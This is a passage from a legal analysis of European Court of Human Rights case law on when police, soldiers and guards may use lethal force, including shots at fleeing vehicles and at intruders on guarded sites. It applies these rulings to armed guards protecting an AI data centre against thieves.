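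The regulation also undermined the investigation, because the prosecutors considered whether Major G. had followed it, not whether it was necessary to shoot two harmless men. They did not reconstruct the shooting, relied on a sketch map with measurements missing, and ignored Petkov's chest wound. The Court held that these failures breached the duty to investigate, and that the prosecutors' approval of the shooting confirmed how defective the regulation was.

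Other cases suggest how precise the rules must be. In *Erdoğan v Turkey* (2006), the Court criticised a 1934 Turkish law that listed a wide range of situations in which police could fire without liability. In *Bakan v Turkey* (2007), it accepted a regulation that exhaustively listed the situations in which gendarmes could fire, made firearms a last resort and required warning shots first.

National law must do more than repeat the Convention's wording. As Korff recounts, a Greek decree of 1991 already allowed police to use firearms "only when absolutely necessary", but in *Makaratzis* the Court still found the legal framework inadequate because the police had no guidelines on planning and controlling their operations. In *Alkhatib v Greece* (2024), which concerned shots by the coast guard at a boat carrying migrants, part of the problem was uncertainty about which rules applied. The same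 uncertainty could arise at a data centre where police, soldiers and company guards all carry weapons.

Bulgaria replaced Regulation 45 in December 2000 with a published decree. Officers now had to consider the nature of the offence and the character of the offender, but the decree still allowed them to use firearms to arrest someone for petty theft. The Court described the decree without ruling on it. Such loose laws were common. Heyns reviewed the legislation of 146 countries and found that many let police use whatever means were "necessary to effect the arrest", or used similar wording.

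The Human Rights Committee requires clear limits on private guards too. A state that authorises private people to use potentially lethal force remains responsible for ensuring they respect the right to life. It must strictly limit their powers, ensure they are adequately trained, and monitor them. A state that licensed armed guards for a data centre without regulating when they could fire would not meet that standard.

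## Toubache and Ghaoui v France: firing at a getaway car

The two conscripts in *Nachova* ran away on foot and could not have hurt anyone by fleeing. Thieves carrying servers would probably leave in a vehicle, and a driver can kill someone with a vehicle. Two French cases show when that danger can justify shooting. In November 2008 a gendarme fired at a burglars' car as it drove off and killed a passenger, and the European Court of Human Rights held that France had breached Article 2. In April 2009 a police officer shot a driver who was accelerating towards another officer, and the Court found no breach.

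### Six shots at a departing car

*Toubache c. France* (2018) is the Court's closest judgment to the case of thieves driving off with stolen goods. On the night of 27–28 November 2008, three men in a stolen car with false number plates stole fuel and then burgled a car-wash shop. They fled from a patrol of three gendarmes, members of a French police force with military status. At 5.15 a.m. the patrol spotted the car again and chased it with siren and lights on. One of the gendarmes, O.G., fired two rubber projectiles from a flash-ball gun, but the driver kept going at speed.

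At the entrance to a town, the driver had to stop because other gendarmes were there dealing with an unrelated road accident. The patrol pulled up behind. O.G. got out, pointed his pistol at the car and shouted "Halte, gendarmerie!" The driver reversed at full throttle, and O.G. jumped out of the way. He ran round to the front, repeated the order and tried to shoot the engine, but his pistol jammed. The driver accelerated towards him, and he had to dodge again. By the time he had cleared the pistol, the car was pulling away. He moved directly behind it and opened fire.

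O.G. fired six times in three to five seconds. He was 2.5 metres from the car at the first shot and less than five metres away for the next three, but more than 20 metres by the end. He said that he had aimed at the right-hand tyre and that the gun had risen as the car drew away. One of the last two bullets hit a man on the back seat in the heart. The car got away, and at 5.50 a.m. the man's body was found at the fire station in Montataire, the town north of Paris where he lived. His parents, Mohammed and Sikina Toubache, brought the case.

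### How the French courts justified the shooting

In France, investigating judges look into serious cases and decide whether to send them for trial. The two judges here accepted the first four shots because O.G. had given warnings, the driver had nearly run him over, and bullets aimed low at close range might have stopped the car. They did not accept the last two. It was dark, the car was zigzagging and gathering speed, and recoil had lifted the gun until the line of fire was almost horizontal. The chance of stopping the car was close to nil, and the chance of hitting someone inside had risen sharply. The judges sent O.G. for trial for involuntary manslaughter.

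The prosecution appealed, and in July 2013 the court of appeal in Amiens dropped the case. It reasoned that because everything else had failed, O.G. could legitimately conclude that only gunfire would make the driver stop, so the gunfire was absolutely necessary. The court relied on an article of the Defence Code that let gendarmes fire at vehicles they could not otherwise stop, together with a rule that nobody is criminally liable for doing what legislation authorises. It did not rely on self-defence. The Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, upheld the decision in 2014.

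*Nachova* had already ruled out this reasoning. The Amiens court did not ask how much harm would follow if the burglars escaped.

### Why Strasbourg found a breach

The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a breach in *Toubache*. It accepted that O.G. had been trying to make a lawful arrest and had aimed at the car. But he knew that three people were in it and knew the risks of shooting at a moving vehicle. The Court said that so great a risk to life is justified only as a last resort, to avoid a very clear and imminent danger from the driver if he gets away. It took this test from its 2008 judgment in *Juozaitienė and Bikulčius v Lithuania*.

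The offences were against property. Nobody claimed that the men were armed or that the gendarmes could have taken them for terrorists. The French government's strongest point was that the driver had twice driven at O.G., which it said showed how dangerous the occupants were. The Court agreed that the driver had been dangerous, but held that he alone was responsible for those manoeuvres and that his passengers could not simply be equated with him. More importantly, O.G. fired when the car was leaving and nobody's life was still in danger. The government had not shown that the driving threatened other road users at that point. The Court therefore did not accept that O.G. honestly believed anyone was in danger when he fired the fatal shot.

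The Court counted in the gendarmes' favour that they had tried the siren, the flash-ball and warnings first, and that they had no time to prepare. These points did not outweigh the lack of any urgent need to stop the car. The parents received €60,000 in damages.

The judgment leaves it unclear whether the first four shots were justified. The Court's finding concerns the son's death, which the fifth or sixth shot caused, and the Court did not say that the investigating judges were wrong to accept the earlier shots. But it also said that the threat did not require stopping the car immediately with potentially lethal fire. That reasoning applies to a shot from 2.5 metres as well as one from 20, so police would be unwise to read the judgment as allowing close-range shots at the tyres of departing burglars.

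### The driver in the Tours car park

*Ghaoui c. France* (2025) began with a routine check on the night of 14–15 April 2009, when three uniformed officers from a police dog unit noticed two men behaving suspiciously in a car park in Tours. One of them, Ryad Ghaoui, had a sports bag containing more than €125,000 that he was to transport for drug traffickers. The officers did not know this. When the men saw the police, each got into his own car.

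Officer R. walked in front of Ghaoui's Audi to reach the driver's side and signalled him to stop. Officer B. stood by the car's front right corner. Ghaoui accelerated towards R., who was three to five metres away. B. fired twice in quick succession. The second bullet went through the passenger window and hit Ghaoui below the right shoulder blade. The car struck R. and slightly injured his leg and foot. Ghaoui, who was unarmed, was left paraplegic.

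Ghaoui said he had panicked because of the money and had meant to steer left, round R. Some of the evidence supported him. A vehicle expert thought the Audi had moved off slowly enough for someone in its path to get clear. B. himself told investigators Ghaoui could have escaped to the left without touching R. In 2019 an investigating judge ordered B. to stand trial because of serious doubt about whether he had still needed to fire when the second bullet struck. The court of appeal in Orléans reversed this. It found that the parked cars on either side had prevented Ghaoui from turning left at once, that B. had fired both shots at almost the same moment, and that the bullet had entered from the side, not from behind. It held that B. had acted in lawful defence of his colleague.

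The European Court of Human Rights found no breach, again unanimously. B. had fired to defend R. from unlawful violence, so the defence purpose applied. Although Ghaoui was frightened, unarmed and unknown to the police, B. could reasonably have thought that he was about to run R. over. B. had aimed at Ghaoui's upper body, but the car's bodywork covered the rest of him. B. had no time for a warning shot, and the Court declined to speculate about whether he could have shot at the wheels.

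The Court relied on the French courts' findings about the shooting, which it held were neither arbitrary nor manifestly unreasonable, rather than making its own. It held that Ghaoui had not cast serious doubt on them. It also found the investigation adequate, although some expert reports came nine years late and a French court had already awarded him €5,400 for the delay.

### What separates the two cases

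The clearest difference is where people stood when the shots were fired. R. was in front of the Audi as it came at him, while O.G. was behind a car that had already passed him. A few seconds earlier, O.G. had twice been in much the same position as R. If his pistol had worked while the driver was accelerating at him, France could have relied on the defence purpose, and the case might well have gone the other way.

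B. also faced far more uncertainty than O.G. did. He had a second or two to guess whether the driver would turn, and under *McCann* an honest mistake can be excused. O.G. could see that the car was leaving and knew that it had passengers, and he told investigators that long-range shots were inaccurate and could injure someone. In *Ghaoui* the Court distinguished *Toubache* as a case of six shots at a departing car, the last of which killed a passenger.

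Neither the fugitives' earlier conduct nor what they were carrying explains the different results. The police did not suspect either group of a violent offence before the confrontation, and the Court did not mention Ghaoui's €125,000 when it assessed the force. If thieves drove a van full of servers at a guard, another guard could shoot to save the first one's life, but neither could shoot to stop the van once it had passed them both.

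Ghaoui also argued that the police should have blocked the car park exit, but the Court rejected this because the officers had come across him by chance. A state could not use that defence for guards it had posted permanently at a data centre. It could also have trained those guards not to step in front of vehicles.

### Guerdner: an escape from custody

*Guerdner et autres c. France* (2014) partly settles a question that *Nachova* left open, which is how much weight a suspect's violent past should carry. Gendarmes in Draguignan were holding Joseph Guerdner over an armed gang robbery that had involved a kidnapping. They had found a pistol in his car. On the evening of 23 May 2008 one of them, C.M., took him to a stairwell window to smoke. When the light went out and C.M. moved towards the switch, Guerdner jumped 4.6 metres to the ground, with his wrists handcuffed and another cuff on one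 ankle. C.M. fired seven shots from the window. The last three hit Guerdner from 16 to 18 metres, and he died. C.M. said that he had aimed low, but he could see only a silhouette.

The suspected offence was violent, so the prohibition in *Nachova* did not strictly apply. The Court still held that Article 2 ruled out any potentially lethal force in these circumstances, even if Guerdner might escape. He was unarmed and shackled, the building was full of gendarmes, and C.M. could have reached the bottom of the stairs in under 14 seconds. The state was in breach even though C.M.'s acquittal stood. A jury court had acquitted him on the ground that the law authorised his shots.

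The Court added that nothing showed Guerdner's escape would have had irreversible harmful consequences. A government might rely on that remark where thieves have taken something they can copy, such as model weights. The argument would be weak, because four years later, in *Toubache*, the Court considered only danger to people.

### Chebab: a burglary suspect with a knife

In *Chebab c. France* (2019), a police officer had shot a suspect at close range. At about 4.30 a.m. on 8 March 2000, a resident of Thionville, in north-eastern France, reported that two men were trying to break into flats. Two police dog handlers found them on a bench behind the building. One handler, B.S., followed Fouhed Chebab into the dark and shot him through the base of the neck. B.S. said that Chebab had backed him against a fence and tried to stab him. Chebab, who survived, said that he had kept his knife in his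 pocket and that B.S. had hit him and then shot him.

The Court accepted the account of the officer, B.S. His partner had seen Chebab advancing with an arm outstretched, and two other officers had seen the knife on the ground with its blade open. B.S. had come to arrest a suspected thief, but he was justified in firing because he reasonably thought his life was in danger.

The investigation, however, breached Article 2. The authorities lost Chebab's clothes, which an expert might have used to work out the distance of the shot. Two officers gave statements in almost identical words. No judge investigated the shooting until Chebab himself lodged a complaint, more than two years later. The Court's two findings are uncomfortable together, because it said that it had no convincing evidence to contradict the French courts' version of events, but the authorities had lost some of the evidence that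 might have done so.

The Court's findings in the four cases were as follows.

| Case | Rules on firearms | Use of force | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Toubache* | No finding | Breach | No finding |
| *Ghaoui* | Not contested | No breach | No breach |
| *Guerdner* | No breach | Breach | No breach |
| *Chebab* | No finding | No breach | Breach |

### The French rule on firing at vehicles

In 2008 the text of French law gave gendarmes wider powers to shoot than it gave the police. As *Guerdner* explains, article L2338-3 of the Defence Code, which carried over a rule from a 1903 decree, let gendarmes fire when they had no other way to immobilise a vehicle whose driver ignored an order to stop. The article did not require the driver to be dangerous. The Court of Cassation added a requirement of absolute necessity in 2003, and official circulars repeated it. But the circular in force in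 2008 explained absolute necessity as the lack of any other means of stopping the fugitive or the vehicle, and the Amiens court later reasoned in the same way.

In *Guerdner*, the European Court of Human Rights held that these rules, read with the circulars and the case law, protected life well enough. That conclusion looks generous in hindsight, because the French courts used the same rules to excuse the shooting in *Toubache*.

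A law of 28 February 2017 gave police and gendarmes a common rule, article L435-1 of the Internal Security Code. Any use of firearms must now be absolutely necessary and strictly proportionate, and it must fall within one of five situations. Under the fourth, officers may fire at a vehicle if they cannot otherwise immobilise it, the driver has ignored an order to stop, and the occupants are likely to endanger someone's life or physical integrity as they flee. Another allows officers to fire, after two warnings, if they cannot otherwise defend the place they occupy. Police posted at a data centre might cite it, but Article 2 of the Convention does not list the defence of a place among the purposes that can justify lethal force.

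Critics object mainly to the word *susceptibles* ("likely"). SAF (2025), a French lawyers' union, pointed out in a note to the UN Committee against Torture that the government's first draft had required an imminent threat. The Conseil d'État, which advises on bills, reviewed only that draft. The criticism has force, because the driver in *Toubache* had just driven at a gendarme twice, and an officer today could plausibly say that the occupants were likely to endanger someone. Only the general requirement of necessity and proportionality could then rule out the last two shots. The article also refers to "occupants", although the Court refused to treat passengers like the driver.

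According to SAF (2026), officers relying on the article have killed at least 35 people in vehicles since 2017, five times as many as before. The change in the law may not account for the whole increase. *La justification pénale des violences policières*, a French law-journal paper, reports that police killings of all kinds have doubled since 2020 compared with the 2010s. But the rise SAF counts for vehicles is much larger, which suggests that something specific to vehicles has changed. A bill in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, proposed tighter conditions for firing at vehicles and better firearms training.

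The Court did not examine the vehicle clause of the 2017 law in *Toubache* or *Ghaoui*, because both cases concerned events before the law was passed. Defenders of the law can still cite *Toubache*, where the Court noted that France had since written the principles of its case law into legislation.

### The 2026 presumption

In November 2026 the French parliament went further in the officers' favour. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à reconnaître une présomption de légitime défense* (2026) leaves the vehicle clause unchanged but adds a presumption that police and gendarmes who fire have acted in one of the permitted situations, and that their force was absolutely necessary and strictly proportionate. Any contrary evidence can rebut the presumption at any time. The Senate passed the same text on 20 November by 205 votes to 110 (Messéant, 2026, *La présomption d'usage légal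 des armes n'est pas un « permis de tuer »*). The left called it a licence to kill (Mollier-Sabet, 2026, *La proposition de loi instaurant une présomption de légitime défense*) and planned to challenge it before the Constitutional Council, which can strike down a law before it takes effect.

The government proposed this version of the presumption in an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, citing terrorism, organised crime and increasingly extreme violence against officers. According to a draft committee report on an earlier version, the aim was not to widen the situations in which officers may fire. The vehicle clause does not widen them, but the presumption changes the burden of proof. SAF argues that in practice the families of the dead will have to show that a shot was unjustified.

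The presumption would not help France in Strasbourg, where the government lost *Toubache* partly because it had not shown that the car endangered anyone. It could even create new breaches if investigators relied on it and did not collect ballistic evidence or clothing. France would then risk repeating the failures in *Chebab*, even where the officer had been right to fire.

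## Nika v Albania: state guards defending a closed site

The police in the French cases met their suspects on roads and in car parks. Guards at a data centre would be defending a closed site, and a government might argue that some sites are so important that guards may shoot people who break in. The British draft of Article 2 at one point mentioned closed places, but the final text does not.

In *Nika v. Albania* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a breach of Article 2 over shots that guards fired to protect the prime minister's office. However, one sentence of the judgment appears to leave open the use of force to protect property in narrow circumstances.

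### The shots outside the prime minister's office

Albania's National Guard protects senior officials and certain state buildings, including the prime minister's office in Tirana. The main opposition party announced a protest there for 21 January 2011 and gave the police the route in advance. Two days before, the Guard's commander-in-chief told his units to draw up plans. Under one unit's plan, six officers were to be prepared to shoot if protesters broke through the cordons. The officers had assault rifles, with both blank and live ammunition.

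At about 2.30 p.m. some protesters began throwing stones and other hard objects at the police. Officers used tear gas and a water cannon in response, and protesters threw petrol bombs and set cars on fire. At about 4 p.m. a small group stormed a car gate and got 20 or 30 metres into the yard. Guards with shields and truncheons pushed them out. Very soon afterwards, several guards opened fire.

The shots killed three protesters on the spot. A fourth man, identified in the judgment as A.N., was standing near the pavement across the boulevard when a bullet hit him in the head, and he died two weeks later. None of the four had been in the yard or was acting violently. The clashes also injured 81 guards, 27 police officers and about 45 other people. A.N.'s wife and two daughters took the case to the European Court of Human Rights.

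The commander told prosecutors that he had not ordered anyone to fire, but that each guard could decide for himself to fire to protect the buildings. The officers said they had fired only into the air. An appeal court in Tirana convicted the commander and one other officer of negligent manslaughter for two of the other deaths, although it held that firing into the air was generally a lawful way to repel a break-in. In Strasbourg, the government conceded that the Guard had used disproportionate force and that A.N. had not attacked the building.

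### Whether a building can justify force

The Court considered the three purposes in Article 2. The guards had not been making an arrest, which left defending people from violence and quelling a riot. The protest had been violent for an hour and a half, but other guards had already cleared the yard when the live bullets were fired. Nothing showed that the remaining protesters seriously and immediately endangered anyone, including the officials inside. As in *Toubache*, the Court looked at the danger at the moment of the shots and gave little weight to the earlier violence.

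In the Albanian proceedings, lethal force had been justified mainly by the security of the building. The Court held that this could not "in itself" be a legitimate ground for such force in the circumstances. The building housed the head of government during what the government called an attempted coup, so the security of a company's server hall would hardly be a stronger justification.

The Court also criticised Albanian law. The Firearms Act of 1998 let guards fire to protect property from serious damage, provided they caused no more damage than they prevented. The Court accepted that one could read this condition as ruling out most shots fired to defend property, because damage to property is not generally worse than a risk to life. It still found the law deficient because the Act did not explain what exceptional circumstances might justify firing. The National Guard Act was looser and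 allowed guards to use weapons whenever someone attacked a building they were guarding.

The Court then states that Article 2 does not permit "the use of lethal force for the protection of property as such". But in the next sentence it adds that if such force "cannot be completely excluded" in some exceptional circumstances, the law must define those circumstances clearly. A government could pass a law naming the theft of a particularly dangerous AI model as an exceptional circumstance, and claim that it had met this requirement.

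The argument would probably fail. The sentence is conditional, and the Court gave no example of a case that would qualify. A few paragraphs later it repeated that only the three listed purposes can justify lethal force. *Nika* is also a judgment of a seven-judge Chamber, which cannot displace the Grand Chamber's holding in *Nachova*. Albania had conceded the case, so nobody pressed the Court to say how much the sentence would allow. The sentence makes most sense for property whose destruction would directly endanger people, such as a store of explosives, but there the guard could rely on the defence purpose anyway.

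Albania replaced the Firearms Act in 2014. The new Act allows officers to fire only when absolutely necessary, as a last resort, against violent actions that seriously endanger life. The Court noted with apparent approval that firearms could now be used only to protect lives. This reading is generous, because the next paragraph of the same article still mentions a danger of serious damage to someone's property. The Court's reading suggests that it will tolerate some loose wording about property if another rule limits firing to cases where lives are at risk.

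### Orders, warnings and shots in the air

The authorities had known about the protest for days, so the Court did not give them the leeway it gives officers facing a sudden emergency. They had brought one water cannon and a limited amount of tear gas. The regular police had too few gas masks, and some units withdrew behind the building when police tear gas reached them, leaving guards with rifles to face the crowd alone.

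Nobody had decided who could order live fire or who would judge whether it was absolutely necessary. The only instruction on lethal force that the Court could find was the plan to fire if protesters broke the cordons. That plan based the decision to shoot on where the protesters were, whereas the soldiers' rules in Gibraltar had required a danger to life. A data centre's orders would have the same defect if they told guards to fire at anyone who got past the second fence.

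The warning was inadequate too. An officer with a megaphone had told the intruders that they were breaking the law and that "actions will be taken against you". The Court found this too vague, because he did not mention shooting.

The officers' claim that they had fired only into the air did not help the government's case. The Court said that a warning shot must be fired with the gun almost vertical. It found it hard to imagine how a shot at a safe angle could have hit a man in the head at street level, even after a ricochet. If that had happened, the guards had been grossly negligent. Albanian law now prohibits firing into the air to disperse a crowd. Guards inside a server hall could not fire a warning shot upwards without hitting the ceiling.

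### Buffer zones, military areas and sea borders

The Court has applied the same test in forbidden zones, although a secret entry into one, which may lead a state to suspect spying or sabotage, differs from a protest outside a government building.

In *Kakoulli v Turkey* (2005), Turkish soldiers had killed Petros Kakoulli, a Greek Cypriot who went out to gather snails in October 1996 and strayed across the line they were guarding. The Turkish government said he had ignored warnings. The military line divided two hostile sides, so the soldiers had more reason than most guards to suspect a stranger. But the Court found that they fired the last shot when he already lay wounded and threatened nobody. *Nika* cites the judgment for the rule on warning shots and as a comparable case of a victim who posed no serious threat.

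In *Bişar Ayhan v Turkey* (2021), soldiers fired at people in a prohibited military area on the Turkish border, and the Court again found a breach. A state may close such an area and arrest or prosecute those who enter it. But the offence of entering does not bring the shooting under any of the three purposes in Article 2(2) unless those people also endanger someone or the strict conditions for an arrest are met.

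*Alkhatib v Greece* (2024) concerned a sea border. In September 2014, coast guards near the island of Pserimos fired at the engine of a motorboat to stop it carrying Syrians into Greece. A bullet hit a passenger in the head, and he died the following year. The Court found that Greece had breached Article 2 through both the shooting and its unclear rules on firearms. The guards had aimed at the engine, much as the gendarme in *Toubache* had aimed at a tyre, but they should have considered that people might be hidden on board.

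*Almukhlas and Al-Maliki v Greece* (2025) also concerned an intercepted boat. According to a Council of Europe summary, the Court held that the authorities had not conducted the operation so as to minimise the risk to the applicants' son, who was killed. It found no breach on whether the shot was absolutely necessary, because the evidence did not fully establish what had happened. The state may therefore have benefited on that point from its own poor investigation, which the Court found to be a separate breach.

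A state that gives its guards less deadly weapons than guns must still regulate the use of any that can kill. In *Fraisse v France* (2025), a gendarme facing violent protesters at a dam construction site threw a stun grenade that killed Rémi Fraisse, a 21-year-old student. The Court found a breach because France had issued the grenades without a precise framework for their use, according to the legal database policinglaw.info. Gendarmes needed, among other things, training on the dangers and information about the injuries that the grenades could cause.

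### France's highly sensitive military zones

Some national laws give guards at military sites wider powers than police have on the street. Article L4123-12 of the French Defence Code, which originated in a 2005 law on the status of soldiers, protects soldiers from criminal liability for using armed force to prevent or stop an intrusion into a "highly sensitive zone" and to arrest the intruder. They must first give warnings, and the force must be absolutely necessary. These zones contain military property whose loss or destruction could cause very serious harm to the population or endanger the vital interests of national defence.

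In the article's favour, it uses Article 2's own phrase, "absolutely necessary". It also joins stopping the intrusion to arresting the intruder with the word "and", so the government can present every use of force as an attempt at arrest. Some of the zones protect things that could kill very many people. If intruders were trying to reach a nuclear weapon, a soldier could honestly believe that lives depended on stopping them, and Article 2's exception for defending people from unlawful violence might then apply.

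The objection to the French article is that whether force is "absolutely necessary" depends on its purpose, and the article ties it to stopping an intrusion. A soldier could therefore claim to meet the test whenever only a bullet would stop the intruder. The Amiens court made the same mistake in *Toubache* when it judged necessity by whether the shot was needed to stop the car. Calling the shot an arrest does not help, because the limits in *Nachova* would then apply. Article 2 also does not list the vital interests of national defence among the purposes that can justify lethal force.

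French courts could avoid a conflict by reading the article in the light of the Convention to allow lethal force only when the intrusion endangers people. The article would then be compatible with Article 2, but it would add little to self-defence and the defence of others, which French law already recognises. If the courts read it more widely, a soldier might be acquitted even though the state had breached Article 2, as happened with the gendarme in *Guerdner*.

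The article is unlikely to cover a commercial data centre. It protects soldiers, not company guards or police officers, and the zone must contain military property. If the French army kept its own AI system at a base, the government could designate the base as a zone. A company's servers would not become military property merely because their loss would harm the country.

Police posted at a company's data centre would instead come under article L435-1 of the Internal Security Code, the 2017 rule on police firearms. The UN Committee against Torture has criticised that article too. In its 2025 conclusions, which policinglaw.info quotes, the Committee was concerned that the article seemed to have widened police self-defence beyond what was reasonable.

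### Germany's statute on military guards

A German statute of 1965, the UZwGBw, governs the use of force by soldiers of the German armed forces (the Bundeswehr), allied soldiers and civilian guards. Private security companies guard many German barracks, and their guards have powers under the statute only if the defence ministry, or an authority it designates, has conferred them. Guards who fire under these powers are exercising public authority, so the Court would probably treat them as state agents even though a company pays them.

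The statute is more detailed than the old Albanian law. Guards may fire at a person only if milder means have failed or plainly would not work, and they must normally give a warning first. They may aim only to make the person unable to attack or flee. They may fire to prevent certain offences against the Bundeswehr, including offences against its sites and equipment. The offence must be a *Verbrechen*, which carries a minimum sentence of at least a year in prison, or a lesser offence committed with firearms or explosives. They may also fire to stop someone who flees after such an offence.

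These limits rule out shooting at most trespassers and ordinary thieves. But German law classes offences by their sentence, while what matters under Article 2 is danger to people. A burglary by a gang formed to commit repeated thefts can carry a minimum sentence of one year even if nobody is armed. The wording of the statute might therefore allow a guard to shoot at unarmed professional thieves running from a barracks with stolen equipment, which *Nachova* forbids.

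The statute also requires proportionality, and German courts take account of the Convention when they interpret legislation. That is a reasonable defence of the statute when a judge decides a case afterwards, but a weaker one for a guard who has learned a list of offences, because in *Nachova* the Court faulted Bulgaria's rules even though the country's supreme court had required proportionality. The ministry could largely remove the problem by ordering guards to fire only when someone's life is in danger.

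The German statute could apply to a commercial site more easily than the French article could. The statute mainly covers the Bundeswehr's own installations, but the defence ministry can also temporarily close other places when this is indispensable for military security. If the Bundeswehr moved sensitive equipment into a private data centre in a crisis, the ministry might close the building and post guards there. An AI company could not obtain these powers for its own guards just by showing that its model was valuable.

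### Investigating the guards

In *Nika* the Court also found a breach of the duty to investigate, although the Albanian investigation had started well. On the evening of the protest, investigators collected about 500 bullet casings, and within hours prosecutors issued arrest warrants for six senior guards. But the police did not carry out the warrants, citing clerical mistakes. The six gave themselves up 18 days later, by which time they could have agreed on a story.

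Politicians also interfered. A few hours after the shooting, the prime minister said that preliminary reports indicated that the weapons used differed from those of the police and the Guard. Over the next few days he publicly attacked the general prosecutor, partly for ordering the arrests. The Court said in *Nika* that such statements could have discouraged witnesses.

The most damaging failure was the loss of security camera recordings. The prime minister's office handed over footage from one camera and said that the others had been broken since 2009. American experts later found that eleven had been set up to record and someone had reformatted the hard drive at 00.51 on the night after the protest. Guards had been in charge of the server room that night. An Albanian court acquitted the office's IT officer, and nobody established who had deleted the recordings. The Court held that the state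 had to keep the recordings safe while they were in its custody, whoever erased them.

Experts also found that someone had changed the barrel of the commander's pistol. Investigators never explained the bullet marks at head height on the metal fence. They looked for the person who had shot A.N. but did not ask whether the commanders' orders or planning had contributed to the death. The Court doubted that a centralised armed force would have left each guard to decide alone when to fire. In January 2023, twelve years after the protest, Albanian media reported that a recording had emerged of the commander ordering his men to shoot.

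At a data centre, the people with access to the camera system may be colleagues of the guard who fired, so the police should copy the footage and secure the weapons at once. The police should also obtain the guards' standing orders and the radio traffic. Without these, a court cannot tell whether a guard misjudged the danger or was following a bad instruction.

The investigators must also be independent of the people they investigate. In *Ramsahai v the Netherlands* (2007), the Grand Chamber found a breach partly because the officer's own force had handled the first hours of the inquiry. Germany may face a similar complaint over Oisín Osborn, an Irishman whom Hamburg police shot dead in 2019. The Irish Times (2024) reported that the officers had declined to testify, that the case had closed without a trial, and that German police investigate fatal shootings by their own colleagues, alongside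 prosecutors who work closely with the police. By then, his family's complaint to Strasbourg had passed an initial screening. In *Koomen v the Netherlands* (2025), by contrast, the Court was satisfied with the investigation into a police officer's shooting of a man during a scuffle.

### Compensation without prosecution

An Albanian court had awarded A.N.'s wife and daughters about €103,500 each. The European Court rejected the government's argument that this had settled the matter, because compensation alone is not enough when state agents have used force unlawfully. Otherwise, a state could pay for killings while those responsible went unpunished. The Court told Albania to continue the investigation as far as it still could.

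But the duty to investigate does not give a victim a right to see someone prosecuted or convicted. *M.Ö. v the Netherlands* tested how far a state may go in declining to prosecute. According to the European Court of Human Rights' summary of the complaint, *M.Ö. v. the Netherlands* (2019), two Dutch police officers followed a stolen car in May 2017. When it stopped and they tried to arrest the driver, he reversed into their car and drove off. The officers fired eight shots, one of which narrowly missed his head.

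The facts resemble those of *Toubache*, except that the driver survived and, as far as the summary shows, was alone. Prosecutors did not charge the officers, and the driver challenged that decision before the Court of Appeal in The Hague. The court found that the officers had not acted in self-defence and had used force unlawfully, but decided that prosecuting them was not "opportune". Dutch law allows the authorities to drop a case they could bring if they think prosecution would not serve the public interest.

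The Strasbourg court asked the parties whether the Dutch ruling amounted to an admission that Article 2 had been breached, and whether the driver had received sufficient redress without a prosecution. It also asked about disciplinary proceedings. These questions suggest a possible middle course, in which a state openly acknowledges that a shooting was unlawful and disciplines the officers without prosecuting them. That is easier to defend when nobody has died, but even then officers may conclude that they can fire unlawfully at a fleeing car without serious consequences.

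The Court disposed of the case on 13 October 2026 by a decision rather than a judgment, according to its list of recent Article 2 cases. It normally uses decisions to declare complaints inadmissible or strike them out, so it probably did not find a breach. If so, the result gives other governments some support for not prosecuting every unlawful shot, but it does not make the eight shots lawful. It also would not help a state that had never acknowledged that the shooting was unlawful, or whose investigators had lost the evidence.

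The same Dutch procedure is now being used in a case about a fatal shooting. In September 2025, police answering a report of a stolen fat bike, an electric bicycle with thick tyres, shot dead a 15-year-old boy in Capelle aan den IJssel, near Rotterdam. Prosecutors decided not to charge the officer (NL Times, *Cop who fatally shot teen near Rotterdam-area McDonald’s will not face charges*, 2026), and two of the boy's relatives went to court to challenge that decision (NL Times, *Family appealing no-prosecution ruling for police officer who fatally shot 15-year-old*, 2026). If the judges found the shooting unlawful but again declined to order a prosecution, the Netherlands would find it harder to defend the outcome in Strasbourg than in *M.Ö.*, because the person shot died.

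## Collins: when a private person uses the force

In every Strasbourg shooting described so far, the shooter was a police officer, soldier or state guard. Most data centre guards work for private companies. When one of them kills a thief, the absolute necessity test applies only if the killing counts as the state's own act. Otherwise, the less strict standard of the state's positive obligation applies. The English High Court applied that standard in *R (Collins) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2016), after a householder's headlock had left an intruder in a coma.

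### When a private guard acts for the state

The general rules come from the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. They are not a treaty, but the European Court of Human Rights refers to them. Article 5 covers people whom national law has empowered to exercise governmental authority, while they are using that authority. The Commission's commentary gives the example of private security firms whose staff work as prison guards. Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.

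An ordinary company guard exercises no governmental authority. The power to eject a trespasser usually comes from the building's owner, and in many countries anyone may detain a thief caught in the act. Licensing does not change this, because the state is only regulating guards, much as it regulates taxi drivers. But if a government gave guards at important data centres special powers like those of the civilian guards at German barracks, it would probably have to justify any shots they fired as its own use of force.

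The state can also be responsible without any such law if it directs a private person's actions. During the Maidan protests in Ukraine in 2013 and 2014, the police hired men known as *titushky* to act against demonstrators. JURIST's *Europe court confirms multiple rights violations by police during 2013 Ukraine protests* (2021) describes them as working under police control. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Shmorgunov and Others v. Ukraine* (2021), their abuses formed part of the case against the state. So if a police officer tells a company guard over the phone to stop a van by any means, the state may be responsible for what the guard does. General police advice about fences and cameras would not make it responsible.

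When a company hires off-duty police officers as guards, the state's responsibility depends more on how the officers act than on who pays them. In a case reported in sud.ua's *The ECHR found Ukraine responsible for the beating of a man*, the Court held Ukraine responsible for off-duty officers because they had in effect been using police powers. By contrast, in *Makuchyan and Minasyan v Azerbaijan and Hungary* (2020), the Court treated a murder by an Azerbaijani army officer on a training course in Budapest as a private act, even though Azerbaijan later pardoned and promoted him. It would be hard to argue that an off-duty officer who showed a burglar a police badge and then fired was acting as a private guard.

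Working alongside state forces is not enough by itself to have a killing by a private person treated like one by a state agent. In *Angelova and Iliev v Bulgaria* (2007), in a passage that the High Court quoted in *Collins*, the European Court of Human Rights grouped killings by state agents with killings by "private parties with their collusion", and distinguished both from a purely private attack. Collusion suggests that the authorities knew about the private violence and helped or tolerated it. If police and company guards lay in wait together for thieves and a guard shot one dead, the thief's family might struggle to prove collusion, but they could still complain about the police's part in the planning, as the families did in *McCann*.

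### What the state owes when the force is private

If the guard's act is private, the thief's family can complain that the state failed in its positive obligation. (German lawyers disagree about whether Article 2 also binds private people directly.) The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ribcheva and Others v. Bulgaria* (2021) sets out the main parts of this obligation. A state must have laws that effectively deter threats to life in any activity, "public or not", in which life may be at stake. In some circumstances the authorities must also take practical steps against a particular danger.

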